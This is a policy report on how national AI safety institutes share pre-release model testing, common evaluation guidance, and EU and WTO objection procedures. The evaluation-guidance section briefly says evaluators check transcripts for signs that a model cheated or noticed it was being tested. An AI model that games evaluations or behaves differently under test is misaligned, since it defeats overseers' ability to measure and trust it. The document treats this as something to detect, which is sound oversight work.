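Suppose a developer allows 30 days of testing before release and the US institute tests first. If it took ten days, UK AISI could finish its automated tests and do some manual work in the remaining 20, by its own estimates of how long tests take. If the US institute took 20 days, UK AISI would have time only for a quick automated run, and the developer would have almost no time to respond. If the US institute took all 30, UK AISI could not test the model before release, just as under home-only testing.

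One advantage of home-first testing is that it gives the second institute a finding to review. That institute could rerun a sample of tasks, read the records of what the model did, and concentrate on what the first team neglected, but only if the home institute shares its evidence. If the evidence is classified, the second institute gets less time than it would in parallel testing and learns nothing extra.

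In the parallel tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, neither institute had to wait for the other. Parallel testers who compare results only at the end also can't sway each other's conclusions, and a surprising difference between their results can expose a fault, as it did in the Network's pilot. However, parallel testing gives two governments access before either has repaired its own systems, and the developer has to support two teams at once.

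A second institute gets the least access when only the developer's home institute tests a model. After an ordinary release, UK AISI can buy access, but unless the developer helps, it will be testing the public version with safeguards on. It could not buy access to Mythos 5.1, which was not on general sale.

A fixed head start for American agencies would meet most of each government's stated needs. The agencies could have the model to themselves for the first ten days, and both institutes could then test it for the remaining 20. The developer would have to count the release date from the day the British institute got access, because otherwise any delay in the American review would leave the British institute less time to test. The American government would probably object that repairing a hospital or power network takes much longer than ten days, which is true, but it also takes longer than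 30.

### Making access harder to withdraw

Parliament could give UK AISI a legal power to demand models before their release in Britain, as the European Commission can demand access for its own evaluations. Developers would then have to provide access, but the US government could still prevent it by banning a model's export. The company would have to break one country's law or keep the model out of Britain, and it would probably keep the model out. A developer under compulsion may also hand over the minimum and stop volunteering the advice and reduced-safeguard versions that make tests informative. The Trump administration, which has told CAISI to guard against burdensome foreign regulation, would probably object too.

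A legal power would still help when a company simply prefers not to take part. Britain is a large enough market that companies would take the threat seriously. Burnham has so far relied on persuasion. On 30 November, he called for independent experts to assess how well companies manage their risks, and he offered UK AISI's help. He wants countries to agree on safeguards in a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027, but that will be too late to affect the models companies release before then.

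Others want Britain to depend less on American technology. After the export controls, Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* described access to the strongest models as a question of national resilience. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* reports that the Commons science committee also called for a published strategy on sovereign capability, meaning technology that Britain controls itself. In June, the government put its investment at £1.6 billion, with £500 million going directly to British AI firms and £1.1 billion to hardware. A strong British model would be useful to scientists and might give the government something to trade. But it would not let UK AISI inspect an American model, and the investment is small compared with what the leading developers spend.

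Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute rely less on pre-release testing. It could support British companies that check AI systems, help government buyers decide what to require, and do more research on subjects such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They concede that supporting these companies would require a wider mandate, and they warn against overstretching the technical staff. The plan would protect the institute from another sudden loss of access, but it would also make the institute less likely to find a fault while the developer can still delay the release. The government seems to want more of both kinds of work, and in October it promised UK AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

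New American legislation might make testing more predictable but not help foreign institutes. Anthropic has drafted a bill under which outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review large developers and report any imminent severe risk within 72 hours. Only the department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge. Baker Botts' summary in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) does not mention foreign evaluators. The bill is an early private draft that competes with several others.

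The easiest improvement would be a public record of access. For each major model, UK AISI could publish the date it received the model, whether the safeguards were on, and the release date, without revealing any findings. The MPs' 2024 proposal went further by asking the government to name companies that refused access. Ministers may fear that publicity would damage relations with developers, and a company could respond by offering a token day or two of access. But the dates would show this, and Parliament would not have to learn from a leak that testing had stopped. Narayan warned in October that a country using someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

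## Peer comment on shared testing guidance

Testing methods are the easiest subject for the Network's members to work on together, because institutes can comment on them without an unreleased model or any government's permission. Since 2024, the members have published three texts on methods: a joint statement on risk assessment, a list of agreed points and open questions, and a guidance document for outside evaluators.

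### From risk to measurement

The EU AI Office coordinated the first text with the United Kingdom, according to the European Commission. The US Department of Commerce reported that the members announced it just before their founding meeting in San Francisco. Experts from companies, universities and civil society attended that meeting, but the text was already finished.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) lists six qualities of a good assessment: actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. An actionable assessment might compare the estimated risk with a tolerance level set in advance, so that the result points to a particular safeguard. A reproducible one lets outside evaluators repeat and check the work. But the members asked for transparency and reproducibility only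 as far as possible. They also kept the "flexibility to conduct, apply, and adapt" any risk assessment, so an institute could ignore all six qualities without breaking a commitment.

The second text came out in February 2026, after the San Diego meeting. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement. Evaluators should:

- state the purpose of a test before running it
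- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them
- decide whether they want a model's best performance or its typical performance
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- write the main findings for non-specialists
- include estimates of uncertainty
- consider different languages and cultures.

The members had not agreed whether an evaluation should rest on a "risk model", a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real harm. The 2024 statement had called for assessments that connect to real-world harms. The two texts are consistent, because an evaluation is only one part of a risk assessment, but the members had moved towards the part they could most easily agree on.

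They completed the third text, a 20-page guidance document, around the time of their July 2026 meeting in Seoul. It covers only automated tests, in which software or another language model grades the answers, and only those that use existing benchmarks.

### What the guidance asks of an evaluator

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science sets out the work in roughly this order:

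1. Write down why you are testing and exactly what ability you want to measure.
2. Survey the existing benchmarks. Read some of the questions yourself, and check whether they are too easy, too hard or likely to be in the model's training data.
3. Write a protocol that fixes the questions, prompts, settings and scoring. Decide whether automated grading would distort the thing you want to measure, and compare a sample of its grades with human ones.
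4. Adjust the prompts and settings until the model shows the level of ability you want to measure, and record every change, including the ones you discard.
5. Write the code in separate modules with version numbers.
6. Start with small runs, then do the full one. Keep the complete logs of the model and of any automated grader, along with the model's version and provider.
7. Read transcripts for faults, for signs that the model cheated or noticed the test, and for a provider that served a weakened version of the model.

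The most specific rule is that evaluators should split their questions, setting aside two to five for first experiments, using 70–80% to adjust their prompts, and keeping 20–30% unseen for the final score. If an evaluator tries thirty prompts and reports the best score on the same questions, that score partly reflects luck that won't carry over to new questions. The Network considers this one of the most common and serious mistakes in such work.

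Following the rule makes the final score less precise because fewer questions are left to calculate it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post for the Network by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. If the evaluator had kept only 25 of those questions for the final score and the model got 21 right, the interval would run from about 65% to 94%. The score would be less biased by tuning but would hardly separate a good model from a mediocre one. According to a footnote in the guidance, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and very large benchmarks need a smaller share for tuning.

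The advice on cost, by contrast, is that evaluators should "consider the trade-off between thoroughness and cost". Any tester, careful or careless, could claim to have done that, and no reviewer could prove them wrong.

One check in the guidance can expose a broken set-up but looks too weak to detect a moderately degraded model. The guidance recommends that evaluators compare results on the small exploratory set with the developer's published scores to find out whether a provider is serving a degraded model. With five questions, a model that is right 90% of the time gets them all right in 59% of attempts. If degradation had lowered its accuracy to 80%, it would still get all five right in 33% of attempts.

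The members' guidance does not cover building new tests, interpreting results, testing safeguards, testing agents, measuring how a model tends to behave, or studying how much it helps a person with a task. It therefore applies fully to only a small part of what UK AISI and CAISI published on Claude, o1 and Kimi K3, such as CAISI's multiple-choice questions in biology. It does not fully apply to the jailbreaks, which tested safeguards, or to the network attack, which tested an agent. The members believe that many of the practices also apply to testing agents.

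The members call preregistration best practice, but they mention it only in the glossary and not in any of the steps. Evaluators who preregister write down, review and approve their plan before they get the model. This could be more useful between institutes than most of the steps, because a foreign colleague could object to a plan before anyone had a result to defend.

### Who wrote it, and who could comment

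In February, UK AISI said that it would lead the drafting as Network Coordinator. The finished document lists no authors and credits its content to the members' work. Australia contributed through its institute, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Companies attended the San Diego and Seoul meetings and could raise points there, but there is no known public call for comments on the Network's draft. The members have not published the draft, their comments on it or any dissent.

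The public could comment on the American text that the guidance builds on. CAISI released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments by email for 60 days. CAISI did not plan to publish the comments, though NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* warned that the law might require their disclosure. Some commenters published their own. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offers research on how reliably agents perform, and civil rights groups sent a *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). Suggestions from either could have reached the Network through CAISI, but outsiders cannot trace them, and the Network's document still cites the first version of the American draft.

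The missing record matters because the text changed between February and July. The guidance contains no instruction on languages or cultures, although the members had listed this among their eight agreed points and had run two exercises that tested models in nine or ten languages. It also omits the subject of the American draft's third part, analysing and reporting results, including the February points on separate reports and readable findings. The members may have narrowed the scope or saved these subjects for later, or someone may have objected.

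In July 2025, members of the Network discussed renaming it but dropped the idea because some of them opposed it, the head of the South Korean institute told MLex. *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025) does not identify the opponents. By December, the members had agreed to the change after British-led calls for it, according to *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025). The disagreement over the name became public only through a press interview, so technical disagreements about sample sizes are likely to stay private.

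No institute appears to have said publicly that it will follow the guidance in its own tests. The members wrote it for "third-party evaluators", especially new ones that test models for businesses and governments. Australia recommends it to such organisations but makes no commitment of its own. The closest thing to a requirement is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the guidance cites in a footnote. Under the code, evaluations should be valid and reproducible, but it is addressed to developers.

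### What the members have not settled

Several institutes accompanied the guidance with signed posts on the questions left open in February. The posts are the best public evidence of what individual members think. They refer to one another politely, and none criticises the shared guidance.

Canada's institute addressed what evaluators should publish. It wants them to disclose as much as possible, including their conflicts of interest, but to withhold dangerous test material, the details of successful attacks on safeguards, and test questions that developers might use in training. The public would get enough to understand a result, trusted bodies would get more, and the developer would get the full findings, including vulnerabilities.

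Canada counts the Network's members among the trusted bodies and suggests that evaluators could send them jailbreak methods securely. Thurnherr, writing about British and American interests, recommends deciding case by case whether to share detailed test methods with these members. Canada has run no models in the joint exercises, so it would mostly receive such material, and the countries that would mostly send it have more to lose from a leak.

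France's institute addressed how to set priorities, which the guidance leaves open in two places. According to UK AISI's summary of the French post, the institute recommends starting from the decision a test will inform, including who will make it and which results would change the next step. It then recommends beginning with light tests and going deeper only if evaluators find something. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, similarly propose reserving costly safety tests for models that exceed a set level of capability or are meant for high-risk uses.

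This is sensible for the EU AI Office, which has decisions to make under the AI Act. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes work by the office and the research centre on how much testing the Act's duties should involve. An institute that cannot delay or restrict a model would have to answer the French question differently, since none of its results would oblige anyone to act. Starting with a quick, low-effort test is also risky, because it may miss an ability that a determined attacker would find, and the evaluator would then stop looking.

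The hardest open question is how far a test result measures risk. One reason, as Singapore's contribution shows, is that people use systems, which combine a model with filters, tools and company data, and a model with excellent benchmark scores can still fail inside one. A customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy, and an agent might pay the wrong refund. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) offers two ways to decide what counts as a pass. Evaluators can name failures they will not accept, however rarely they occur, or they can compare the system with its previous version, with similar systems or with a person doing the same job.

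Both are useful to a company choosing a chatbot. They are harder to apply when assessing how much a new model helps with cyberattacks, because almost any relevant ability also has legitimate uses and the previous version may already have been dangerous. Singapore acknowledges that results from different settings are difficult to compare. A foreign institute could therefore accept all the results in a report and still disagree about how dangerous the model is.

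### The route through formal standards

Guidance can carry more weight if a standards body adopts it, because buyers can then write it into contracts and inspectors can check against it. NIST has prepared a "zero draft", an early text on AI testing intended to fit with the standards of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations. NIST invited comments on the outline in 2025 and made the submissions public.

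The Japan AI Safety Institute has a working group on conformity assessment, which means checking that a product or organisation meets a standard. Its *Release of FY 2025 Conformity Assessment Sub-Working Group Activity Report* describes a review of existing schemes and of work in the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI.

These are national efforts, and the Network does not appear to have submitted a joint text to a standards body. In August 2026, NIST opened comments on another of its own drafts. The draft gives organisations a four-stage method for building evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The Network had left out this subject, among others. If its members take it up later, they will probably start from an American text again.

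### Do common methods have to come before review?

Writing guidance first gives reviewers a standard to judge against. In the pilot, three institutes got three different scores on the SQuAD 2.0 reading test. None had made a mistake, so none could have told another that its score was wrong. Under agreed methods, some choices that were once matters of preference count as faults. A reviewer can now object that an evaluator tuned prompts on the final questions, threw away the logs or never checked the automated grader against human graders. An institute that helped write those rules would find it awkward to reject the objection.

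But the pilot also shows that some review can start without agreed methods. The teams found the fault in Singapore's maths score by reading one another's logs, 20 months before the guidance existed. They needed no common standard to recognise it, because everyone agrees that software should not cut off a model's answer. Reviewers need a common standard mainly for questions of judgement, such as whether the testers tried hard enough or what a middling score means. The guidance partly covers the first question, but the members excluded interpretation, which includes the second. Nobody has announced a text that would set agreed methods for such questions, so institutes that want to review one another's judgements soon would have to start without one.

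A sceptic would go further and say that a text needing ten governments' consent can contain only what they all do already. The origins of the guidance support this. NIST wrote in February that the emerging consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", and the three-way split of questions comes from UK AISI's protocol. Some British rules are also stricter than the common ones. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations*, written for contributors to its library of tests, prescribes a minimum set of statistics for each type of score, including the standard error, while the Network asks only for "appropriate" measures of uncertainty and gives examples.

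The objection is right about the two best-equipped members but too strong for the rest. Most of the ten have run few tests of their own, and the guidance gives a new evaluator in Nairobi or Ottawa a usable list of mistakes to avoid. It is also stricter in places than the members' own practice. It calls for several attempts at each question, whereas in the 2025 exercise on data leakage and fraud each model had one attempt per task in each language. That exercise tested agents, so the rule would not strictly have applied to it, although the reason for the rule would have.

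Each institute could make the guidance useful for review by adding a page to its next published evaluation that lists where it departed from the common methods and why. Institutes in other countries could then dispute particular choices, and after a year or two the members would know which of their rules they follow. The page would not reveal dangerous prompts or company secrets.

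## Notification with a right to comment or object: the European and trade procedures

Members of the Network can comment on a shared text, but nobody has to reply to them. Under EU and world trade law, governments must tell one another about certain decisions, often before taking them, and wait a fixed time for objections. In some procedures, an objection leads to a ruling that binds both sides. The newest procedures, in the EU's AI Act, have hardly any record yet, but those in data protection, product rules and world trade have been running for years.

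### Who may certify an AI system

The AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Before some of these systems can go on sale, an outside body, usually a testing company, has to check that they meet the rules. Each country approves its own testing bodies, but their certificates are valid across the EU, so a careless body in one country is a problem for all the others.

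Under Article 30 of the Act, a country that approves a body must notify the European Commission and the other member states. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to require that, from July 2026, the notice use a common list of codes for the kinds of AI the body may assess. One code covers remote biometric identification and another covers emerging technologies, including agents. Other governments can therefore see whether a body with a background in a field such as medical devices now claims expertise in agents.

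They have two weeks to object if the notice includes an accreditation certificate, a formal confirmation of the body's competence. If it includes other documents, they have two months, according to the text of *Article 30* published by activemind.legal. The body may start work only if nobody objects in that time. If somebody does, the Commission consults the country and the body and decides whether the approval was justified. *Article 30* requires the Commission to start these consultations "without delay" but sets no date for the decision, so a single objection can hold up a testing body for some time.

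In two weeks, other governments can recognise a company with a bad reputation, but they cannot find out whether its staff can test an AI agent. For accredited bodies, they mostly rely on whoever issued the certificate.

An approval can still be withdrawn if no one objected in time. Under the Act's original text, published by the Council of the European Union, the Commission must investigate whenever there is reason to doubt a body's competence. It can ask the country to suspend or withdraw the approval, and if the country refuses, the Commission can do either itself. By then the body may have issued certificates for products already on sale, and the country has to work out which certificates to cancel.

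The 2026 amendments also let some testing bodies start assessing AI before they go through this procedure. Bodies already approved under certain other EU product laws may assess the AI in those products if their earlier approval covered points such as staff expertise. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for approval under the AI Act.

### When one country bans an AI system

The Act's other objection procedure applies after a national authority has found a system that breaks the rules and presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose that in 2028 the Dutch authority finds that a French company's software for screening job applicants discriminates against women. The European Commission's *Article 79* and the European Commission's *Article 81* give the steps:

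1. The Dutch authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the software within 15 working days at most. If the problem extends beyond the Netherlands, it tells the Commission and the other member states what it found and ordered.
2. If the company does not comply, the authority restricts or bans the software in the Netherlands and notifies the Commission and the other countries of the ban.
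3. The other countries' authorities have three months to object. If the case concerns a practice that the Act prohibits outright, they have 30 days.
4. If neither they nor the Commission object, the ban counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere have to make sure that suitable restrictions apply in their own markets.
5. If another authority objects, or the Commission thinks the ban breaches EU law, the Commission consults the Dutch authority and the company. It has six months to rule, or 60 days for a prohibited practice.
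6. If the Commission upholds the ban, every member state has to restrict the software. If it does not, the Netherlands has to lift the ban.

The Commission's six months start with the Dutch notice, so if France objects on the last day of the three months, the Commission has only three months left to investigate and rule.

The notice must include "all available details", including the alleged fault, the risk, the measure taken and the company's arguments. A colleague in another country therefore sees both sides, which readers of the institutes' joint reports usually do not. The list does not mention test records or access to the software, although a colleague could argue that "all available details" includes the records.

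The greater weakness is that other authorities can object only to a restriction. If the Dutch authority had tested the software and wrongly concluded that it was harmless, it would have sent no notice under these articles. Other authorities could still have opened their own evaluations, but nobody would have alerted them to the case. This matters for AI safety, where wrongly declaring a system safe is usually more dangerous than wrongly restricting it.

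Authorities have also had few cases to practise on. The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for AI in certain regulated products, to August 2028. Until then, the most likely cases involve prohibited practices, for which the shorter time limits apply.

### General-purpose models have one supervisor

None of these steps applies to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, so a member state cannot ban one through Article 79 and wait for other member states to object. *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives only the Commission the power to enforce the rules for these models and requires it to entrust the work to the EU AI Office. The Commission's powers to enforce the duties on the most advanced models took effect on 2 August 2026, according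 to its page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls this division between the Commission and the member states a "hybrid enforcement model". In July, the Commission took on more of the enforcement. Its AI Office is now also solely responsible for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The exceptions for the first group include AI in regulated products, and systems used by the police, banks and courts.

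Grok appears to be covered on both grounds, because xAI makes the model and the chatbot and has built the chatbot into the social network X. A new ban on AI systems that produce sexualised images of real people without their consent applies from 2 December 2026. A national authority that suspected Grok of breaking the ban would have to ask the AI Office to act.

Such a request must set out the facts and the reasons for suspicion. The AI Office must then take "utmost account" of it and, within four months, either announce that it will use its powers or explain why not. This gives national authorities a right to an answer when the supervisor has done nothing, which Article 79 does not. But four months is a long time in an industry where OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in less than three.

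Before the AI Office bans or restricts a system, it must notify the authority of each affected market. It consults national authorities "where appropriate". The amendments set no period for objections and name nobody to rule on them, so an authority that disagrees can object but cannot stop the decision.

### Data protection: a draft that colleagues can overturn

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives national authorities much more power over one another's decisions. When a company handles personal data in several EU countries, the authority in the country where it has its main European office leads the case. For many American technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The authorities of the other countries affected can object to the lead authority's draft decision.

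Under Article 60 of the GDPR, the other data protection authorities concerned have four weeks to object to a draft decision. An objection must be "relevant and reasoned", which means it must concern whether the company broke the law or whether the planned action against it is lawful, and must show clearly why the draft would put people's rights at significant risk. Preferring a larger fine is not enough by itself.

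The lead authority can accept the objection and circulate a revised draft, and the others then have two weeks to object to it. If it rejects the objection, or considers it irrelevant or poorly reasoned, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which consists mainly of the heads of the national authorities. Under Article 65, the board has one month to rule by a two-thirds majority, and can take another month if the case is complex. If it still can't reach a two-thirds majority, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority. The lead authority must then adopt a final decision based on the ruling.

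If none of the authorities concerned objects in time, the GDPR treats them all as agreeing with the draft and being bound by it, even those that did not read it.

The lead authority has to circulate its draft decision even when the draft clears the company. The other authorities can therefore object that it missed a breach or set too light a penalty, which they could not do under the AI Act's procedure for national bans.

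### How objections raised WhatsApp's fine

In December 2018, the Irish authority began to investigate whether WhatsApp had told people clearly enough what it did with their data. Two years later, it sent the other authorities a draft decision that found several breaches and proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million. Eight authorities objected, including those of France, Italy and Poland. The Irish authority could not agree with them and referred the case to the EDPB on 3 June 2021. The board ruled on 28 July, and the Irish authority announced its final decision on 2 September.

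| | Irish draft, December 2020 | Final decision, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Time for WhatsApp to comply | Six months | Three months |
| Principle of transparency | No separate breach | Breached |
| Data on people who did not use WhatsApp | Not personal data once WhatsApp had scrambled it | Still personal data |

The dispute over non-users concerned their phone numbers, which WhatsApp could collect from a user's address book and turn into a scrambled code. The Irish authority had concluded that nobody could be identified from the code. The board disagreed, which meant that WhatsApp had failed to inform non-users too and that the breach was more serious. The board also told the Irish authority to consider the turnover of WhatsApp's parent company, Facebook, when setting the fine.

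This counts as substantive review on nearly every part of the five-question test. Skilled reviewers commented before the decision was final, the lead authority had to answer them, and anyone can compare the draft with the result. The review is weakest on evidence, because the reviewers worked mainly from the Irish file and did not investigate WhatsApp themselves. In January 2025, the EU's General Court partly addressed this weakness in a dispute over other cases against Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It held that the board can order a lead authority to investigate further if an objection shows that the authority's inquiry was too narrow.

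### Nine rulings among hundreds of decisions

In 2025, authorities registered 414 new cross-border cases and started 1,299 procedures under Article 60, of which 572 (44%) led to final decisions, according to the EDPB (2026). Many of the rest were probably still under way, so the lack of a final decision does not necessarily mean that a procedure was disputed. The board's headline totals do not include the number of drafts that drew an objection.

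From its first such ruling in November 2020 to the end of 2023, the board ruled on nine disputes over draft decisions, eight of them Irish and one French. All nine final decisions were stricter than the drafts in at least one respect. For example, the Irish authority had not planned to fine Meta for transferring data to the United States, but after the board's ruling in 2023, it fined the company €1.2 billion.

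Objections that reached a ruling almost always changed something, but very few cases got that far. The nine rulings do not show how often other authorities persuaded a lead authority earlier, because a lead authority that expects an objection may change its draft before sending it or settle the matter by phone.

The GDPR also has a milder procedure, in which an authority must ask for the EDPB's opinion before adopting certain measures, such as approving a company's internal rules for sending data abroad. Within two weeks of receiving the opinion, the authority must say whether it will change its draft. If it does not plan to follow the opinion, the matter can go to the EDPB for a binding ruling. The EDPB adopted 29 opinions under this procedure in 2025.

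### Where the time goes

The WhatsApp case took almost three years. Objections, negotiation and the ruling took about eight months, of which the board needed only 55 days. The other national authorities had waited two years to see a draft. By then, the Irish authority had chosen which questions to investigate and had a long legal text to defend, so any serious objection was bound to take a lot of work.

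The EU adopted a regulation in late 2025 to deal with both problems, and it will apply from April 2027. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft, or 12 months in simpler cases, with up to 12 more months for the most complex ones. It will also have to send the other authorities an early summary of the main issues, so that they can dispute the scope of an investigation while it is still easy to change.

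The early summary is probably the more useful of the two reforms. The new limit will allow investigations of up to 27 months, and the Irish authority took about 24 to produce its draft on WhatsApp, so the limit might not have sped up that case. But if the other authorities had seen a summary in 2019, they could have raised the question about non-users' phone numbers nearly two years earlier. The privacy group noyb, which has brought many of the best-known complaints, criticised the regulation as too complicated and its deadlines as too long.

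### Draft product rules in the EU

Directive 2015/1535 requires EU countries to notify one another of laws they are still drafting, so that trade barriers can be found before the laws are adopted. If Germany wants to set a technical requirement for a product, or a rule aimed specifically at online services, it first has to send the draft to the Commission, which passes it to the other member states. Germany then has to wait three months, a period called the standstill, before adopting it.

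The Commission and the other countries can respond with comments or a detailed opinion. Germany has to take comments into account "as far as possible", but they do not extend the standstill. A detailed opinion is a claim that the rule would obstruct trade within the EU. It extends the standstill to six months in total, or four for rules on online services, and Germany has to report what it intends to do about the opinion. Germany does not have to accept it, and no neutral body rules on the dispute at this stage.

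If nobody reacts, Germany can adopt the rule after three months, but the silence does not make the rule lawful. The Commission can still take Germany to court over it, and a company can challenge it before a German judge. Silence has a stronger effect under the GDPR, where it binds the supervisory authorities involved to the draft.

The directive sets no penalty for a country that skips the procedure, but the EU's Court of Justice created one in 1996, in a dispute between Belgian makers of burglar alarms. It held that a country cannot enforce a technical rule against anyone if it has not notified the rule. In 2000, the court extended this to rules that a country notifies but adopts too early. Italy had passed a law on olive oil labels during the standstill, and a buyer refused to pay Unilever for oil whose labels did not comply. The court held that the Italian judge should not apply the law.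 Since then, companies have had a reason to check whether governments have notified their rules, because they can win a lawsuit if a government has not.

Countries send around 700 drafts in a typical year. The Commission's public database contains the drafts and shows which of them drew comments or detailed opinions, so anyone can calculate the share that drew a reaction. The share that changed is harder to establish, because someone would have to compare each draft with the adopted law and work out whether the government made a change because of the reaction or for its own reasons. No reliable current figure was found for either share.

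### Notices to the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a similar procedure with many more participants and much less force. Under its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members must give notice of a planned technical regulation if it may significantly affect trade and does not follow an international standard. They must give notice while the regulation can still be changed, allow reasonable time for written comments, discuss the comments on request and take them into account. The WTO committee in charge recommends allowing 60 days for comments. In an urgent case, such as a dangerous product, a government may act first and notify afterwards.

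A comment cannot delay the regulation beyond the comment period, and the country that drafted the regulation can take a comment into account and still reject it. Silence has no legal effect, so a member that did not comment can still complain in the committee years later or start a formal dispute.

WTO members now send more than 4,000 notices a year, including updates to earlier ones. They raise a few dozen new "specific trade concerns" in the committee each year, or roughly one for every hundred notices. This ratio is only a rough guide, because some concerns are about regulations that nobody notified. It also leaves out most ordinary comments, which governments usually send directly to each other. The committee's records are therefore not enough to calculate what share of drafts drew a comment or what share changed.

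Under both trade procedures, an exporter who may have to redesign a product has a strong reason to read the draft and ask its government to complain. The data protection authorities have no comparable readers. But exporters mostly want fewer obstacles, so their objections tend to weaken or delay a rule. In the GDPR disputes, the reviewers were regulators, and the nine rulings made decisions stricter. Giving foreign governments a right to object to a safety measure could therefore improve or weaken the measure, depending on which officials use the right and whom they listen to.

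### What silence means in each procedure

| Procedure | Time to react | If nobody reacts | If somebody objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, new testing body | Two weeks or two months | The body may start work | The Commission decides whether the approval was justified |
| AI Act, national ban | Three months, or 30 days for prohibited practices | The ban counts as justified across the EU | The Commission rules within six months or 60 days of the notice |
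| AI Act, restriction of a system by the AI Office | No fixed period | The AI Office decides | The AI Office decides |
| GDPR, draft decision | Four weeks; two for a revised draft | The draft binds all authorities concerned | The lead authority revises it or the EDPB rules |
| Directive 2015/1535, draft rule | Three months | The country may adopt it, but others can still challenge it | A detailed opinion extends the wait and requires a response |
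| WTO, draft regulation | 60 days recommended | No legal effect | The country has to consider the comments and discuss them on request |

Treating silence as consent is practical. If all the authorities concerned had to approve each of several hundred GDPR decisions a year in writing, one understaffed office could delay the others. But the rule also makes it easy to ignore a draft. An authority that objects has to read the file, write a reasoned objection and perhaps strain relations with another authority whose help it will soon need. If it does nothing, it avoids this work, and outsiders cannot tell whether it read the draft.

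### Why few objections prove little

The number of justified objections depends on how many drafts have serious faults and how many of those faults the reviewers find:

justified objections = drafts × share with faults × share of faults found

Suppose reviewers object to three out of 100 drafts and are right each time. If four drafts had faults, the reviewers found 75% of them. If 30 had faults, the reviewers found only 10%, and 27 faulty drafts went through. The published count of objections would be three in both cases.

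The GDPR rulings suggest that authorities review some cases more closely than others. Most of the nine concerned very large companies, such as Meta, Twitter and TikTok, which have users in almost every authority's country. That may be the right priority, since a mistake there affects more people. It may also mean that authorities read a famous company's file closely and accept the others with less scrutiny. More objections would not necessarily be better, because reviewers can object to sound drafts out of habit or to protect a domestic company.

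The EDPB could get better evidence by checking drafts that nobody disputed. Each year, it could draw 30 of them at random and have experts from uninvolved countries read the full files. If the experts found no serious fault in any of the 30, the true share of faulty drafts among those nobody disputed would probably be below 10%. (If the share were exactly 10%, the chance of drawing 30 sound drafts would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.) The experts could miss faults too, but they would at least have read the files. The authorities could also record who opened each draft before the deadline. This would take almost no work and would distinguish authorities that opened a draft and raised no objection from those that never opened it.

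## Proposals for institutes to review one another's decisions

EU law entitles a data protection authority in Paris to see a draft decision by its counterpart in Dublin, object by a deadline and receive an answer. AI safety institutes have no similar procedure, so researchers and campaigners have had to design cooperation between them almost from scratch. Their proposals differ mainly in how much power they give the institutes. Some would give the Network regular meetings and a small permanent staff. Others would have an international body certify governments or bring their safety authorities together, and the most ambitious would let institutes stop a company from developing a model.

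A review procedure has to specify what triggers a notice, who reviews, what evidence the reviewers see, whether their comments are binding, and what happens if the two sides still disagree. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) similarly checks whether reporting duties in national laws specify a recipient, a trigger, a time limit and a consequence. Most of the international proposals leave several of these points open.

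### A better-organised Network

Three think tanks published advice for the Network shortly before its first meeting in November 2024. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington wrote its paper with support from Microsoft. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) recommended meeting about every six months, completing a few specific projects well, and working towards a common approach to testing. It also proposed giving more say to members that contributed more money and expertise, which in practice meant American and British leadership. CSIS wanted the United States to lead partly because the Network's practices would mostly affect American companies.

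*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed three classes of member. Core members, with established institutes and strong cybersecurity, would vote and see everything the Network shared. Associate members would join working groups without a vote, and observers, including companies, would help with particular projects. A small secretariat would have permanent seats for the most developed institutes and rotating seats for the rest. It could run a secure channel for technical details, like the one financial intelligence units use.

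But they advised against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models. They thought the information was too sensitive to share that widely, and that companies and the two leading institutes would prefer to keep their own arrangements. The Network also can't pressure a company the way its home government can. Under this plan, most core members could vote but couldn't examine unreleased models.

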